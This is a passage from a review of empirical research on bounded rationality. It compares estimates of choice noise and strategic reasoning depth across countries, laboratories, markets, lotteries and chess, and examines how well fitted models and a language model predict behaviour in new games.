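Other measures rank countries differently. Marginal Revolution's *Who are the most rational people?* (2021) describes a study in which people in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana came closer to the rational model than people in rich countries, both in their decisions about risk and in their reactions to how a choice was worded. A repeat of the study with a nationally representative American sample mostly matched the older results from rich countries.

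Both results could be right. In the 30-country study, students in poorer countries were on average more willing to take risks, and their choices were noisier. If a researcher counts only expected money, greater willingness to take risks can look like better judgement and could hide the extra noise. How two countries rank can therefore depend on the utility function the researcher assumes.

### Depth of reasoning in different groups

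The evidence on levels does not allow a similar comparison of countries. The guessing-game data that Camerer and colleagues collected came from experiments with different participants and rules, so a difference in τ between two data sets could have many causes. *Cognitive ability and observed behavior in laboratory experiments* (Hanaki, 2019) reports that participants' measured cognitive ability differs widely between laboratories, which makes it hard to attribute a difference between experiments in two countries to the countries themselves.

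Studies of children show more clearly that levels change within a population. Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo (2021) gave people aged 8 and over games solvable by reasoning backwards from a player with an obvious best choice. Equilibrium play became more common with age until about the fifth grade, then stopped rising, but some of the youngest children already played the equilibrium. Eduardo Fe, David Gill and Victoria Prowse (2022) tested more than 700 children and found that cognitive ability and the ability to understand other people's thoughts both predicted their levels. Older children also adjusted their play to what they knew about an opponent's ability.

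Precision may develop over a longer period, since noise in Eckstein and colleagues' learning tasks varied with age among people aged 8 to 30. An estimate from university students could therefore be wrong for children in both respects, and a level estimated at one age may not hold for even a few years.

### Schooling, stakes, language and selection

Differences in the prizes' real value are probably not the main reason noise varied between countries. L'Haridon and Vieider adjusted the prizes for local prices and checked them against the wages of student assistants, while Anllo and colleagues based theirs on the price of a university lunch. These adjustments are imperfect, but precision does not seem very sensitive to stakes. In the experiment by Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves, multiplying the value of a point by 40 at most doubled λ per point. At that rate, the real value of prizes would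 have to differ by a factor of more than 100 to change precision by a factor of 2.6.

Language may explain some of the noise. Students who were not nationals of the country where they took part had about 0.02 more noise than those who were. They may have been reading the instructions in a second language, but they could also differ in other ways. Everyone in the 11-country study was a native speaker of the language used, and the share of correct choices in the learning task still differed between countries. To measure the effect of language, an experimenter could randomly assign bilingual people to do the task in one of their two languages.

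Schooling is a plausible cause of the differences in noise, given the links between noise, grades and field of study. But people who choose economics may already have been more comfortable with numbers. Across countries, schooling, income and experience with tests tend to rise together, and 30 countries are too few to separate their effects reliably. Offering extra schooling by lottery would isolate its effect, and giving a random half of the participants more practice would isolate the effect of familiarity with the task.

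Using students makes countries even harder to compare, because university students may be a much narrower group in one country than in another. L'Haridon and Vieider cite a representative sample from rural Ethiopia whose attitudes to risk resembled those of Ethiopian students, but this does not show that the two groups' choices were equally noisy. Samples of the general population would be better. Failing that, testing students at several universities in each country would show how much estimates vary within a country.

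Culture is the hardest cause to isolate because researchers cannot assign it at random. L'Haridon and Vieider found that questionnaire measures of cultural attitudes, such as individualism, were almost unrelated to noise. However, they compared people within the same country, so this result is weak evidence about cultural differences between countries. Comparing the children of immigrants with classmates from other backgrounds would hold schools, language and prices roughly constant, though families who emigrate are not typical of the country they left. To compare levels of strategic reasoning, researchers would also need to give participants in every country the same opponents. Otherwise, a difference between countries could merely reflect what students expect of their own classmates.

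A developer can measure precision among local users without knowing why it differs from an estimate made elsewhere, but the cause affects how long the new estimate will stay accurate. If people make more errors because the task is unfamiliar, the estimate could be out of date within weeks, whereas a difference due to schooling might persist for decades.

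## Estimates from markets, lotteries and chess

Companies and professional players often make the same kind of decision for years, with far more at stake than a student has in a laboratory. Their decisions might therefore better show how people behave when it matters. But it is harder to estimate a level or a precision from them, because researchers have to measure or assume the payoffs and what the players know, both of which an experimenter can control in a laboratory.

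Suppose a power company asks $40 for a unit of electricity. If the unit costs $38 to produce, the company seems to expect strong competition, but if it costs $25, the company seems to expect its rivals to supply very little. Any conclusion about the company's reasoning therefore depends on the production cost. It also depends on what the company knew, because a company that never heard about a rival's broken power station looks just like one that heard and didn't think about it.

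### Power companies in Texas

Texas opened a wholesale electricity market in 2001. Power companies scheduled most production a day ahead, and an hourly auction covered the difference between scheduled production and actual demand. In its bid for each hour, a company specified how much it would produce at each price. Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, analysed 99 of these auctions from the market's second year. They knew the efficiency of each power station and the price of its fuel, so they could calculate costs instead of inferring them from the bids.

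They assumed that a level-0 company offers just enough power to meet its existing contracts, whatever the price. A level-1 company expects all its rivals to do this, so it believes it has a lot of influence over the price and asks a high price for any extra power. Companies at higher levels expect more competition and offer more power at lower prices.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, each of the 12 companies had its own τ, which depended on the company's size. The smallest company, 11% the size of the largest, had an estimated chance of about 50% of being at level 0, 35% of being at level 1 and 10% of being at level 2, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.7. The same formula implies a τ of roughly 7 or more for the largest company, but the exact value makes little difference because bids at levels 4 and 5 are already very similar.

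The same companies asked too much in auction after auction, while most of the students in Valencia changed level between games. However, the companies were repeating one kind of auction, often with the same staff, so their consistency is evidence only of stability within a task.

The levels also remained predictive when market conditions changed. A nuclear power station shut down for about two months in autumn 2002, which reduced supply and gave the remaining companies more influence over the price. The three largest companies adjusted their bids in response, but the three smallest responded only to changes in their own costs. Hortaçsu and colleagues refitted the model without the shutdown data and used it to predict profits during the shutdown. It explained 56% of the variation in actual profits, compared with 25% for a model in which every company gives the best reply to its rivals' actual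 bids.

A company's size may reflect its stakes as much as its ability. Hortaçsu and colleagues measured size by how much a company would sell if it bid optimally, so larger companies also had more to gain from thinking about the auction. The researchers visited some of the companies and found that large ones had trading floors, employees with PhDs and specially written software, while small ones had few staff for trading. The estimated effect of size fell by almost four fifths once the model included whether any of the trading staff had a degree in economics, business or finance. A small company that hired such people might bid at a higher level within months without any change in how each person reasons.

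Even small companies had millions of dollars a year at stake. The best bids would have earned between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than offering no extra power, depending on the company. Every company except the largest could have increased its earnings by responding optimally to its rivals' bids from three days earlier, which were public in aggregate. Hortaçsu and colleagues consider QRE unsuitable for this market because small companies systematically chose unprofitable bids, whereas QRE predicts that companies choose better options more often.

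The estimates depend heavily on the assumption about level 0. If level-0 companies offered power at cost, higher levels would ask higher prices, and the ranking of companies could reverse. Hortaçsu and colleagues reject this alternative because it cannot produce bids as high as many they observed. Pakes (2017), discussing *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, accepted that research on this question had to start somewhere but noted that it required detailed, previously untested assumptions.

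It is less clear whether the companies learned. Hortaçsu and colleagues found a statistically significant upward trend in the companies' levels, but it was too small to matter. Companies offered about as little power in the second year as in the first. An earlier study of the same market, *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, reports that smaller companies moved closer to the theoretical bids over time.

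### Telephone companies choosing cities

A 1996 law opened local telephone service in the United States to competition. New companies had to choose which cities to enter without knowing how many others would do the same. Goldfarb and Xiao (2010), in *Who thinks about the competition?*, studied the choices of 96 companies in 234 medium-sized cities. In the average city, about 25 companies had a licence and two had entered by 1998.

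Goldfarb and Xiao had no data on profits in each city. They assumed that profit depends on the city's characteristics, such as population and income, and on the number of competitors, and estimated these effects together with τ. A level-0 company in their model enters any city where it would make a profit without competitors. A level-1 company expects every rival to behave this way, so it avoids attractive cities.

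A company may stay out of a city with many potential rivals because it has thought carefully about them, or because each rival would greatly reduce its profits. To separate these explanations, Goldfarb and Xiao used differences between companies' decisions about entering the same city. Companies behave more alike when τ is high than when it is low, because a low τ means there are many level-0 companies, which tend to enter, and many level-1 companies, which tend to stay out.

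The average τ was 2.59 in 1998, which implies that 7.5% of companies were at level 0, 19% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. Managers with five years of experience had a τ 26% higher than those with one year. Among managers with little experience, a degree in economics or business was associated with a τ about 40% higher, but the difference was smaller among experienced managers. Managers who had attended a highly selective university had a τ about 7% higher, though an earlier version of the study by Goldfarb and Xiao found no link with university quality.

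By 2002, the average τ had risen to 4.35. The rise may partly reflect company failures rather than learning, since only about 43% of the companies from 1998 were still in the data, and those with a higher estimated τ in 1998 were more likely to survive. In a market split evenly between companies with a τ of 1 and companies with a τ of 4, the average would rise from 2.5 to 4 without any learning if all the low-τ companies closed. The survivors could also see where their rivals already operated, so they needed less reasoning to predict competition. Goldfarb and Xiao therefore caution that the 2002 figure needs a different interpretation.

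The estimates can't show whether any manager's level was stable, because the model draws a new level for each company in each city to simplify the calculation. Only the company's τ stays the same across cities.

The links with experience and education also depend on the assumption that experience and education affect profits only by helping managers predict competition. Goldfarb and Xiao offer some support for this. After they accounted for which cities companies had entered and the competition there, companies with more experienced and better-educated managers were no more likely to survive. But they acknowledge that such managers might have had better inside information about their rivals' plans, which would look like deeper reasoning.

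### Films withheld from critics

Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first. If everyone reasons perfectly, this should not help the studio. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and studios withhold every film below 50. Moviegoers who realise this will expect a withheld film to have a quality of 25. Studios with films between 25 and 50 would then do better to show them to critics, which lowers the expected quality of withheld films to 12.5. This repeats until studios withhold only the very worst films.

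In *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), Brown, Camerer and Lovallo tested this on 1,414 films released in the United States between 2000 and 2009. They measured quality by critics' ratings, which for withheld films appeared after the opening weekend began. A level-0 moviegoer assumes a withheld film has average quality, 50, and a level-1 moviegoer expects 25. The model has separate values of τ for moviegoers and studios.

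For 2000–2005, the estimated τ for moviegoers was 1.64, almost the same as the median of 1.61 that Camerer and colleagues found in guessing games. But its standard error was 9.9, so the data are compatible with almost any plausible value. For 2006–2009, the estimate was 0. The studios' estimated τ was 100, the highest value the procedure allowed, in the first period and 5.0 in the second, with a standard error of 9.6.

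The evidence for limited reasoning comes more from revenue than from the exact values of τ. Withheld films earned about 6% more on their opening weekend than comparable films in the first period, a difference that could be due to chance, and 30% more in the second. The cognitive hierarchy model predicted gains of 11% and 18% for the two periods, while a model in which moviegoers assume the worst about withheld films predicted losses of 10% and 8%. However, studios choose which films to withhold, so the extra revenue may have another cause, such as unusually good trailers for bad films. Withheld films with expensive marketing did not do especially well, which is some evidence against that explanation.

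It is also unclear how many moviegoers knew that critics had not seen a film. Someone who never looks for reviews behaves like a level-0 moviegoer in this model, however well they can reason about studios.

If the fall from 1.64 to 0 is taken literally, audiences became more naive within a few years. Brown and colleagues suggest that young people who have not yet learned about the practice keep replacing those who have. This could explain why audiences don't improve, but not why they would get worse. They think the lower value for studios may reflect learning, because studios withheld far more films after 2005 and may have realised that audiences were less suspicious than they had thought. If so, the studios' τ fell as they got better at predicting how audiences behave.

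### Laboratory and field values of τ

| Setting | Assumed level-0 behaviour | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing games in 24 data sets | Guesses at random | 1.61 (median) |
| Telephone companies, 1998 | Ignores competitors | 2.59 |
| Telephone companies, 2002 | Ignores competitors | 4.35 |
| Smallest Texas power company in the model | Offers only what its contracts require | About 0.7 |
| Largest Texas power company | Offers only what its contracts require | Roughly 7 or more |
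| Moviegoers, 2000–2005 | Assumes average quality | 1.64 |
| Moviegoers, 2006–2009 | Assumes average quality | 0 |
| Film studios, 2000–2005 | Expects moviegoers to assume average quality | 100 |
| Film studios, 2006–2009 | Expects moviegoers to assume average quality | 5.0 |

Some field values of τ are close to laboratory values, but this doesn't imply a similar depth of reasoning, because level 0 is defined differently. A level-0 telephone company has worked out whether a city would be profitable without competitors, which takes far more thought than a random guess. A level-0 studio gives the best reply to naive moviegoers, which would usually count as level 1.

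The similar values suggest that a few steps of reasoning are often enough to describe behaviour outside the laboratory, but they don't support using one τ everywhere. The value of 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues proposed would put 22% of telephone companies at level 0, about three times the share estimated for 1998. With the 2002 estimate of τ, the share would be 1.3%.

Goldfarb and Xiao expected a higher τ than in most experiments because entering a city is a more important decision. The experiments with higher stakes are consistent with this explanation, but telephone managers also differ from students in age, training and experience. Comparing their τ values cannot show which difference matters.

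### A lottery and a million games of rock-paper-scissors

Lotteries avoid much of the difficulty with payoffs because the rules fix the prizes. In a Swedish game, each player picked a positive whole number, and the lowest number picked by only one player won. Low numbers are attractive, but other players are likely to pick them. With three players and the numbers 1 to 3, each player in the symmetric equilibrium picks 1 about 46% of the time and 2 and 3 about 27% each. A player then has a 29% chance of winning with any of the three numbers.

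Östling, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Testing Game Theory in the Field*, compared seven weeks of the Swedish lottery with a smaller laboratory version and found similar patterns in both. An earlier version of the study, Wang and Östling's *Field and Lab Convergence in Poisson LUPI Games*, reports that players in early rounds picked very low and very high numbers too often and avoided round numbers. A cognitive hierarchy model with noisy choices could explain the main differences from equilibrium.

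Play then moved surprisingly close to equilibrium in both the lottery and its laboratory copy. This is some of the best evidence that a laboratory copy of a game can reproduce behaviour in the original, including how that behaviour changes. Because play changed, estimates from the first week would misdescribe play in the last. The lottery and its copy had the same rules, so their agreement doesn't show that an estimate from either would work in a different game.

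Batzilis, Jaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior in Strategic Settings*, studied about a million matches of rock-paper-scissors on Facebook. Some players could see how often their opponent had previously thrown each option. In equilibrium, everyone plays all three equally often and ignores this history. Many players used it, however, and did so more when they stood to gain more from it.

Even in a game this simple, the estimated type depends on what players are trying to achieve. Suppose an opponent has thrown rock 42% of the time, scissors 38% and paper 20%. Paper is the most likely to win the next throw, but it loses 38% of the time. If ties are replayed, rock is the better choice because it wins 38% of the time and loses only 20%. Batzilis and colleagues found that models in which players maximise their chance of winning a throw and ignore their chance of losing fit better than the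 standard versions. A player who picks paper to maximise the chance of winning would look imprecise under the standard version, even though the choice is perfectly precise under the model that ignores losses.

Experienced players used the information about opponents more effectively and won more often. But unlike participants in the Ochs experiment, these players chose how much to play, so better players may simply have played more.

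### Precision in chess moves

Chess offers an unusually direct measure of precision because programs called engines can estimate the value of every legal move. They usually express these values in pawns, so a move that is half a pawn worse than the best one has a loss of 0.5. The best engines play much better than any human, so their evaluations are a reasonable standard for most positions.

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used such evaluations to estimate skill from moves instead of results. Their rule is more flexible than the logit rule and has two parameters, s for sensitivity and c for consistency. If $p_1$ is the probability of the best move and $\delta_i$ is the loss from move i, the probability of move i is

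$$p_i=p_1^{\,\exp\left((\delta_i/s)^c\right)}$$

The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, which determines $p_1$. A smaller s means a player notices smaller differences, and a larger c makes serious mistakes rarer. The table shows two invented players in a position with three legal moves.

| | Best move | Loss of 0.1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger player (s = 0.08, c = 0.50) | 68% | 31% | 1% |
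| Weaker player (s = 0.16, c = 0.44) | 60% | 32% | 7% |

The players choose the second move about equally often, but the weaker one makes the larger mistake about eight times as often as the stronger one. Regan and Haworth fitted s and c to tournament games by players with different Elo ratings, the standard measure of results in chess. Stronger players generally had a smaller s and a larger c, both of which indicate more precise choices.

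The quality of chess moves at a given rating had also stayed nearly constant over several decades. This is good evidence that a population is stable within one activity, but not that individuals are, because a rating group contains different people in different decades.

An engine's evaluation can differ from the player's own utility. Someone who needs only a draw to win a tournament may choose a safe move over one that the engine prefers. A player may also set a trap that would fail against perfect play but often works against people, or play a good move quickly to save time for later. Regan and Haworth's rule treats all of these as errors. A lost pawn also matters much less to a player who is already winning easily, so Regan and Haworth gave a loss less weight when one side was far ahead.

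Later studies found that errors depend strongly on the position. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied endgames with so few pieces that computers have solved them. A move is a blunder if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so the measure does not depend on an engine's estimates. Measures of a position's difficulty, such as the share of legal moves that are blunders, predicted errors better than the player's rating or the time left. In some positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

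*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), by Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, found that time pressure, fatigue and complexity all affected how far professional chess players departed from an engine's choices. Players departed from the engine more often when they moved faster, but faster moves were also associated with better results. Perhaps players move quickly when they recognise a position and know a good practical move, even if the engine would choose another. A system that treated every departure as an error would underestimate these players when they are playing well.

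A single precision value for each player would therefore be inaccurate even within chess. A rating helps compare players in similar positions, but predicting a particular error also requires knowing the position and how much time the player has left.

### Whether experience carries over

Experience in the telephone industry was associated with a higher τ there, but years of work do not always help. In slides about the Texas market, Hortaçsu and colleagues compare the traders at a large and a small power company. The large company's trader had spent about eight years mostly trading energy, while the small company's had over twenty years of experience, nearly all in operating the power system. This comparison of two people is only an illustration, but small companies generally bid at low levels despite knowing their own power stations well.

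Researchers have tested whether skill transfers by having professionals play unfamiliar games in experiments. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) reported that professional footballers, who have to be unpredictable when they take penalties, played close to equilibrium in a card game similar to a penalty kick. In *Does Experience Teach?*, Wooders (2010) reanalysed the data and concluded that students had come closer to equilibrium than the professionals in several respects. In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) tested American soccer professionals, poker players and bridge players, and found that none of the groups played close to equilibrium.

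The evidence from chess players is also mixed. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot. Reasoning backwards from the last turn implies that the first player should end the game at once. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found in *Field Centipedes* that chess players often did so and that grandmasters always did. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) found in *Checkmate* that chess players almost never did.

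Passing can be sensible if the other player is likely to pass too, so choices in the centipede game depend on beliefs about others as well as on reasoning. Levitt and colleagues therefore also used a game in which players take turns adding a small number to a total, and the first to reach 100 wins. If players can add 1 to 9, someone who always leaves the total at a multiple of 10 will win whatever the opponent does. Many chess players worked this out, but their success was not systematically related to their choices in the centipede game.

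The guessing game gives a more direct comparison with levels. Bühren and Frank (2012), in *Chess Players' Performance Beyond 64 Squares*, ran it with thousands of chess players and found that they guessed much like other people, even the grandmasters. They may still have reasoned well, because a low guess loses if the other players don't reason as far.

These experiments mostly compared play with equilibrium and did not estimate the same person's precision in both settings. They therefore cannot rule out a modest general improvement, but they give little reason to expect a large one. An AI system could use someone's chess rating to predict their chess moves, but it should not assume that the same person will bid precisely in an auction.

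## Tests of whether fitted models predict behaviour in new games

The strongest argument for using fitted values of λ and τ in AI systems is that these values can predict a group's behaviour well even if they are wrong for most of its members. In the Valencia price-setting game, a model fitted to other games predicted the average prices, even though it described almost every student incorrectly.

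Researchers test a model by fitting it to some games or groups and using the same parameter values to predict others. Testing it on the data used to fit it would be too easy, because a flexible model also fits chance patterns in that data. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) ranked models by fit and by prediction on each of its data sets, and a model's two ranks matched only 45% of the time.

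### Ten experiments pooled

Wright and Leyton-Brown collected 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games from ten studies, and converted all payoffs to cents so that λ had the same units throughout. They divided the games into ten parts, fitted each model to nine parts and predicted choices in the tenth. This tests prediction in new games, but only weakly tests prediction for new groups of people, because the models were fitted to other games from the same studies.

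Wright and Leyton-Brown compared QRE, level-k and cognitive hierarchy models with Stahl and Wilson's combined model, in which players have a level and also make logit errors. QRE predicted better than the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models in five data sets and worse in the others. The combined model predicted best overall. They concluded that noise and limited depth of reasoning are separate features of behaviour, because combining them should have gained little if they were two descriptions of the same thing.

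In a game with three options, random guessing gives the option a person actually chose a probability of 33%. The cognitive hierarchy model gives it about 39% on average, and adding logit errors raises that to about 40%. People choose differently in the same game, so even a perfect forecast of the group would give the chosen option an average probability far below 100%. Each tenth of the pooled data contains about 1,400 choices, and multiplying the improvements for all of them produces a very large figure. For each tenth, the cognitive hierarchy model made the actual choices about 10⁹⁰ times as probable as random guessing did. Adding logit errors raised the figure to 10¹¹⁰.

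The fitted values of τ varied a good deal. The last column shows the share of people that each value places at level 0.

| Data and model | τ | Share at level 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposed by Camerer and colleagues | 1.5 | 22% |
| Stahl and Wilson's 1994 data, no errors | 1.43 | 24% |
| All ten data sets, no errors | 0.70–0.76 | 47–50% |
| Four games with more than five options, no errors | 0.22 | 80% |
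| All ten data sets, with logit errors | 1.12 | 33% |

The median estimate of τ without errors was below 1 for eight of the ten data sets. Only Stahl and Wilson's 1994 data supported a value near 1.5, and that data set is small.

Adding errors to the model raised the estimate of τ from about 0.73 to 1.12 for the same choices. In the model without errors, everyone above level 0 gives the best reply to their beliefs, so all poor choices must be attributed to level-0 players. Once λ accounts for some of those choices, the model needs fewer level-0 players, and the estimate of τ rises. A designer who uses τ from one kind of model in the other will therefore start with the wrong value.

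Wright and Leyton-Brown always prefer fitting the model to the particular application, but for anyone who needs a starting point they recommend the version with errors, with a τ of 1.12 and a λ of 0.20 for each cent of payoff. With this λ, a person picks the better of two options 88% of the time if it seems to be worth 10 cents more, and almost always if it seems to be worth a dollar more. Most of the ten studies paid one to three cents per point. In Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves's experiment, precision per dollar fell steeply with the larger prize, so this λ doesn't extend to larger stakes.

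Predictions also depend on the assumed level-0 play, as Wright and Leyton-Brown point out in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016). In an early version of that work, replacing random level-0 play with a rule that weighs five features of the game significantly improved predictions.

### Predicting the most popular option

Predicting the most popular option in a game is easier than predicting how many people choose each one. Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, tested this easier task on 86 games with three options, all from studies that Wright and Leyton-Brown had also used. Random guessing is right a third of the time. Choosing at random among the options that belong to a Nash equilibrium was right in 42% of the games, and choosing the level-1 option was right in 72%.

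The exact value of τ hardly matters for this task, because the cognitive hierarchy model predicts the level-1 option in these games for every τ above 0 and up to 1.25. A population with a τ of 0.3 would get the same forecast as one with a τ of 1.2.

A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a game, was right in 77% of the games. Fudenberg and Liang then looked at the nine games that the tree predicted correctly and the level-1 rule did not. In one of them, option 1 pays 45, 50 or 21 points, depending on the opponent's choice, and option 3 pays 40, 100 or 0. A level-1 player picks option 3 because its average is higher, 47 against 39, but 81% of people picked option 1. Someone who valued points by their square root would also pick option 1, which then averages 6.1 against 5.4 for option 3.

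Fudenberg and Liang therefore added risk aversion to the level-1 rule, and the new rule correctly predicted the most popular option in 89% of games with randomly generated payoffs. Those games tended to be strategically simpler than the laboratory ones. To find harder games, Fudenberg and Liang used a computer to search for 200 in which it predicted that fewer than half of the players would follow the rule, and recruited 40 people to play each one. The rule predicted choices poorly in those games. A better predictor was whether an option belonged to a Nash equilibrium that both players preferred to any other. A hybrid that selected one of the two rules for each game did better than either across all the games.

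A rule's accuracy thus depends heavily on which games researchers test it on. In the 2017 version of the study, Fudenberg and Liang went beyond choosing between rules and used play in one set of games to predict how a model's parameters would change in new games. This also improved the forecasts.

### From one group of people to another

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested prediction across groups, using lotteries instead of games. They had data from 44 groups of participants, 30 of them from l'Haridon and Vieider's study of 30 countries. They fitted each model to one group and used it to predict how much guaranteed money people in another group would consider as good as a given lottery.

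They measured success in three ways. The transfer error is the typical size of a model's errors in the new group. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so the normalised transfer error divides the transfer error by the smallest error that any of the models achieves when fitted to the new group. The transfer deterioration divides it by the error of the same model when fitted to the new group. For example, suppose a model fitted to German data makes a typical error of $3 in Brazil. If refitting it to Brazilian data would reduce the error to $2.40, and the best model for Brazil has an error of $2, the normalised transfer error is 1.5 and the transfer deterioration is 1.25.

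Andrews and colleagues compared economic models with flexible machine-learning methods. The economic models included cumulative prospect theory, which has four parameters for how people value gains, losses and probabilities. The machine-learning methods included a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. When trained and tested on the same group, the machine-learning methods had smaller errors than the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but the advantage was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the random forest's.

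Transfer to another group reversed the ranking. The table leaves out the best and worst 5% of transfers.

| Model | Normalised transfer error |
|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 to 6.42 |

The random forest often transferred well, but its failures were much worse. They came from changes in the lotteries rather than differences between groups of people. When Andrews and colleagues used only the data from the 30 countries, where people had valued nearly identical sets of lotteries, the transfer errors of the economic models and the machine-learning methods were indistinguishable.

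A simplified example from the study shows why. Suppose people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A model with a utility curve can fit this exactly, and so can a decision tree that always predicts $3. If another group values the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. But suppose a new lottery offers a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, and people value it at $11. The utility curve predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3.

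The random forest did especially badly after training on groups that had seen only one pair of prizes at different probabilities. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap between the methods. A flexible model therefore needs training data that cover the kinds of decisions it must predict, and more data on the same kind of decision is not a substitute.

These results concern average valuations. They support the use of economic structure in new tasks, but do not show that anyone's precision stays constant.

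### Letting noise depend on the game

A precision that varies between games could still be useful if the game's payoffs predicted it. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, on a much larger scale than earlier work. They generated 2,416 games with two options per player and payoffs between 1 and 50 points, and recorded 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in the United States. Each person played 20 games without seeing any results between games, and was paid a bonus of one cent per point for one game picked at random.

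As a benchmark, they trained a neural network to predict directly from the payoffs what share of people choose each option. A model's completeness is its improvement over random guessing as a percentage of the network's improvement. They then replaced the fixed parameters of a model with levels, logit errors and risk aversion, one by one, with small networks that calculate a value for each game. The model still calculates expected payoffs and applies the logit rule, but parameters such as λ can vary between games.

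| Model | What varies between games | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Nothing | 22% |
| Level 1 | Nothing | 82% |
| Level 2, with a separate belief about the opponent's noise | Nothing | 86% |
| Level 1 | Own noise | 91% |
| Level 2, with a separate belief about the opponent's noise | Own noise and the belief | 96% |
| Mix of levels 0 to 3 | Own noise, the belief and the mix of levels | 97% |

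Using a single set of parameters for every game achieves most of the possible predictive performance, and letting noise vary between games closes most of the remaining gap. Letting reasoning depth vary as well adds only one point. That is weak evidence that depth was constant, because a game with two options gives little information about how deeply people reason.

In a 2024 preprint of the study, Zhu and colleagues trained the models on the main experiment and also tested them on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants. The best model with fixed parameters was typically off by about 13 percentage points when predicting the share of people who chose an option, compared with 9 points for the model in which all the parameters varied. With only about 40 choices per game, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 6 or 7 points, so the model with varying parameters was fairly close to the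 best accuracy possible on these data.

### Which games make people noisier

Zhu and colleagues then looked for simple features of a game that could explain its estimated noise. People's choices were less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They were noisier when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, when an option's payoff depended strongly on the opponent, and when the options were hard to compare.

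Two options are harder to compare when the better one depends on the opponent's move. If A pays 30 or 25 and B pays 25 or 20, depending on that move, A is better by 5 either way. If A pays 40 or 10 and B pays 20 or 30, A is better by 20 in the first case and worse by 20 in the second, so the player has to weigh the two cases against each other.

Precision per point was also lower in games where the player's maximum payoff was larger. Zhu and colleagues had expected the opposite, but the result fits the experiments on stakes.

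The strongest feature in their analysis was inequality. People's choices were noisier the more their own highest possible payoff exceeded their opponent's. The model leaves out concern for fairness, so what looks like noise may be people acting on that concern. The network that sets λ may be correcting for such omissions. That would not harm forecasts of choices, but it would make λ a misleading measure of how many mistakes people make.

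Zhu and colleagues combined the features into an index of complexity. People took longer on games with a higher index and felt less sure of their answers, although both correlations were weak, between 0.21 and 0.24. The index explained a third of the variation between games in estimated noise. The network captured more of this variation, but nobody can calculate its output by hand or easily check the reasons for it.

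### Predictable variation

Suppose λ is 1 in easy games and 0.25 in hard ones, and one option is worth 2 more than the other. People choose the better option 88% of the time in the easy games and 62% in the hard ones. A system with a single λ fitted to both kinds would forecast 75% for every game and be off by 13 points each time. A system that can identify the hard games from their payoffs can forecast both kinds correctly.

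Now suppose λ takes the same two values but changes at random from game to game. With a single λ, the system would make errors of the same size, but studying the payoffs would not reduce them. It could only forecast 75% and allow for a wide range of outcomes.

Both cases would count as instability in a table of fitted values, but they need different remedies. Zhu and colleagues' results show that much of the variation between games is predictable, at least for American adults playing small games for cents. They averaged over people, so their results do not show whether one person's precision is equally predictable. They acknowledge that payoffs and opponents' intentions are often unclear outside the laboratory. A system without the payoffs cannot calculate how complex the game is.

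### A language model trained on experiments

A model can also predict behaviour without separate parameters for noise and depth. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a large language model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, all described in words. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also predicted behaviour when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, and in some kinds of task absent from the training data.

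*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. The paper adds that Centaur would probably do well on any data with some statistical regularity, including data that did not come from people. If so, its accuracy is not evidence that it captures how people think.

This objection is to Centaur as an explanation and doesn't show that its forecasts are wrong, but it affects how far to trust them in a new setting. A utility curve at least gives a stated reason why choices about $10 should predict choices about $20. For Centaur, the main evidence is that it has passed tests in other settings. Its training covers far more kinds of task than the random forest's lottery data, which should help, but it could still fail as the random forest did on a task unlike any of the 160 experiments.

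### Constants, functions and learned models

A constant is most useful to a designer who has no data and needs only a forecast for a group. Wright and Leyton-Brown's values could be used for people new to a game with small stakes. The designer would have to convert λ to the right units and keep the rest of the model the values were estimated with, including random play at level 0.

If the system knows the payoffs, a λ that varies with the game is better than a fixed one. The complexity index depends only on the payoffs, so a designer could use it to lower λ in games that are hard to work out. The index's weights were fitted to games with two options and may be wrong for an auction or a negotiation, so the designer would have to refit them to choices from that setting.

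A learned model makes sense where there are many recorded choices from the setting itself. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) cites studies in which machine learning predicted bargaining, choice under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages better than classic economic models did. But the results on lotteries suggest that a learned model's accuracy could drop sharply when the decisions change, even if the people stay the same. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), which concerns robots and control systems that have to anticipate what people will do, recommends also drawing on psychological theory where possible. Zhu and colleagues' models do this, and they lost only 3% to 4% of the unrestricted network's improvement over random guessing.

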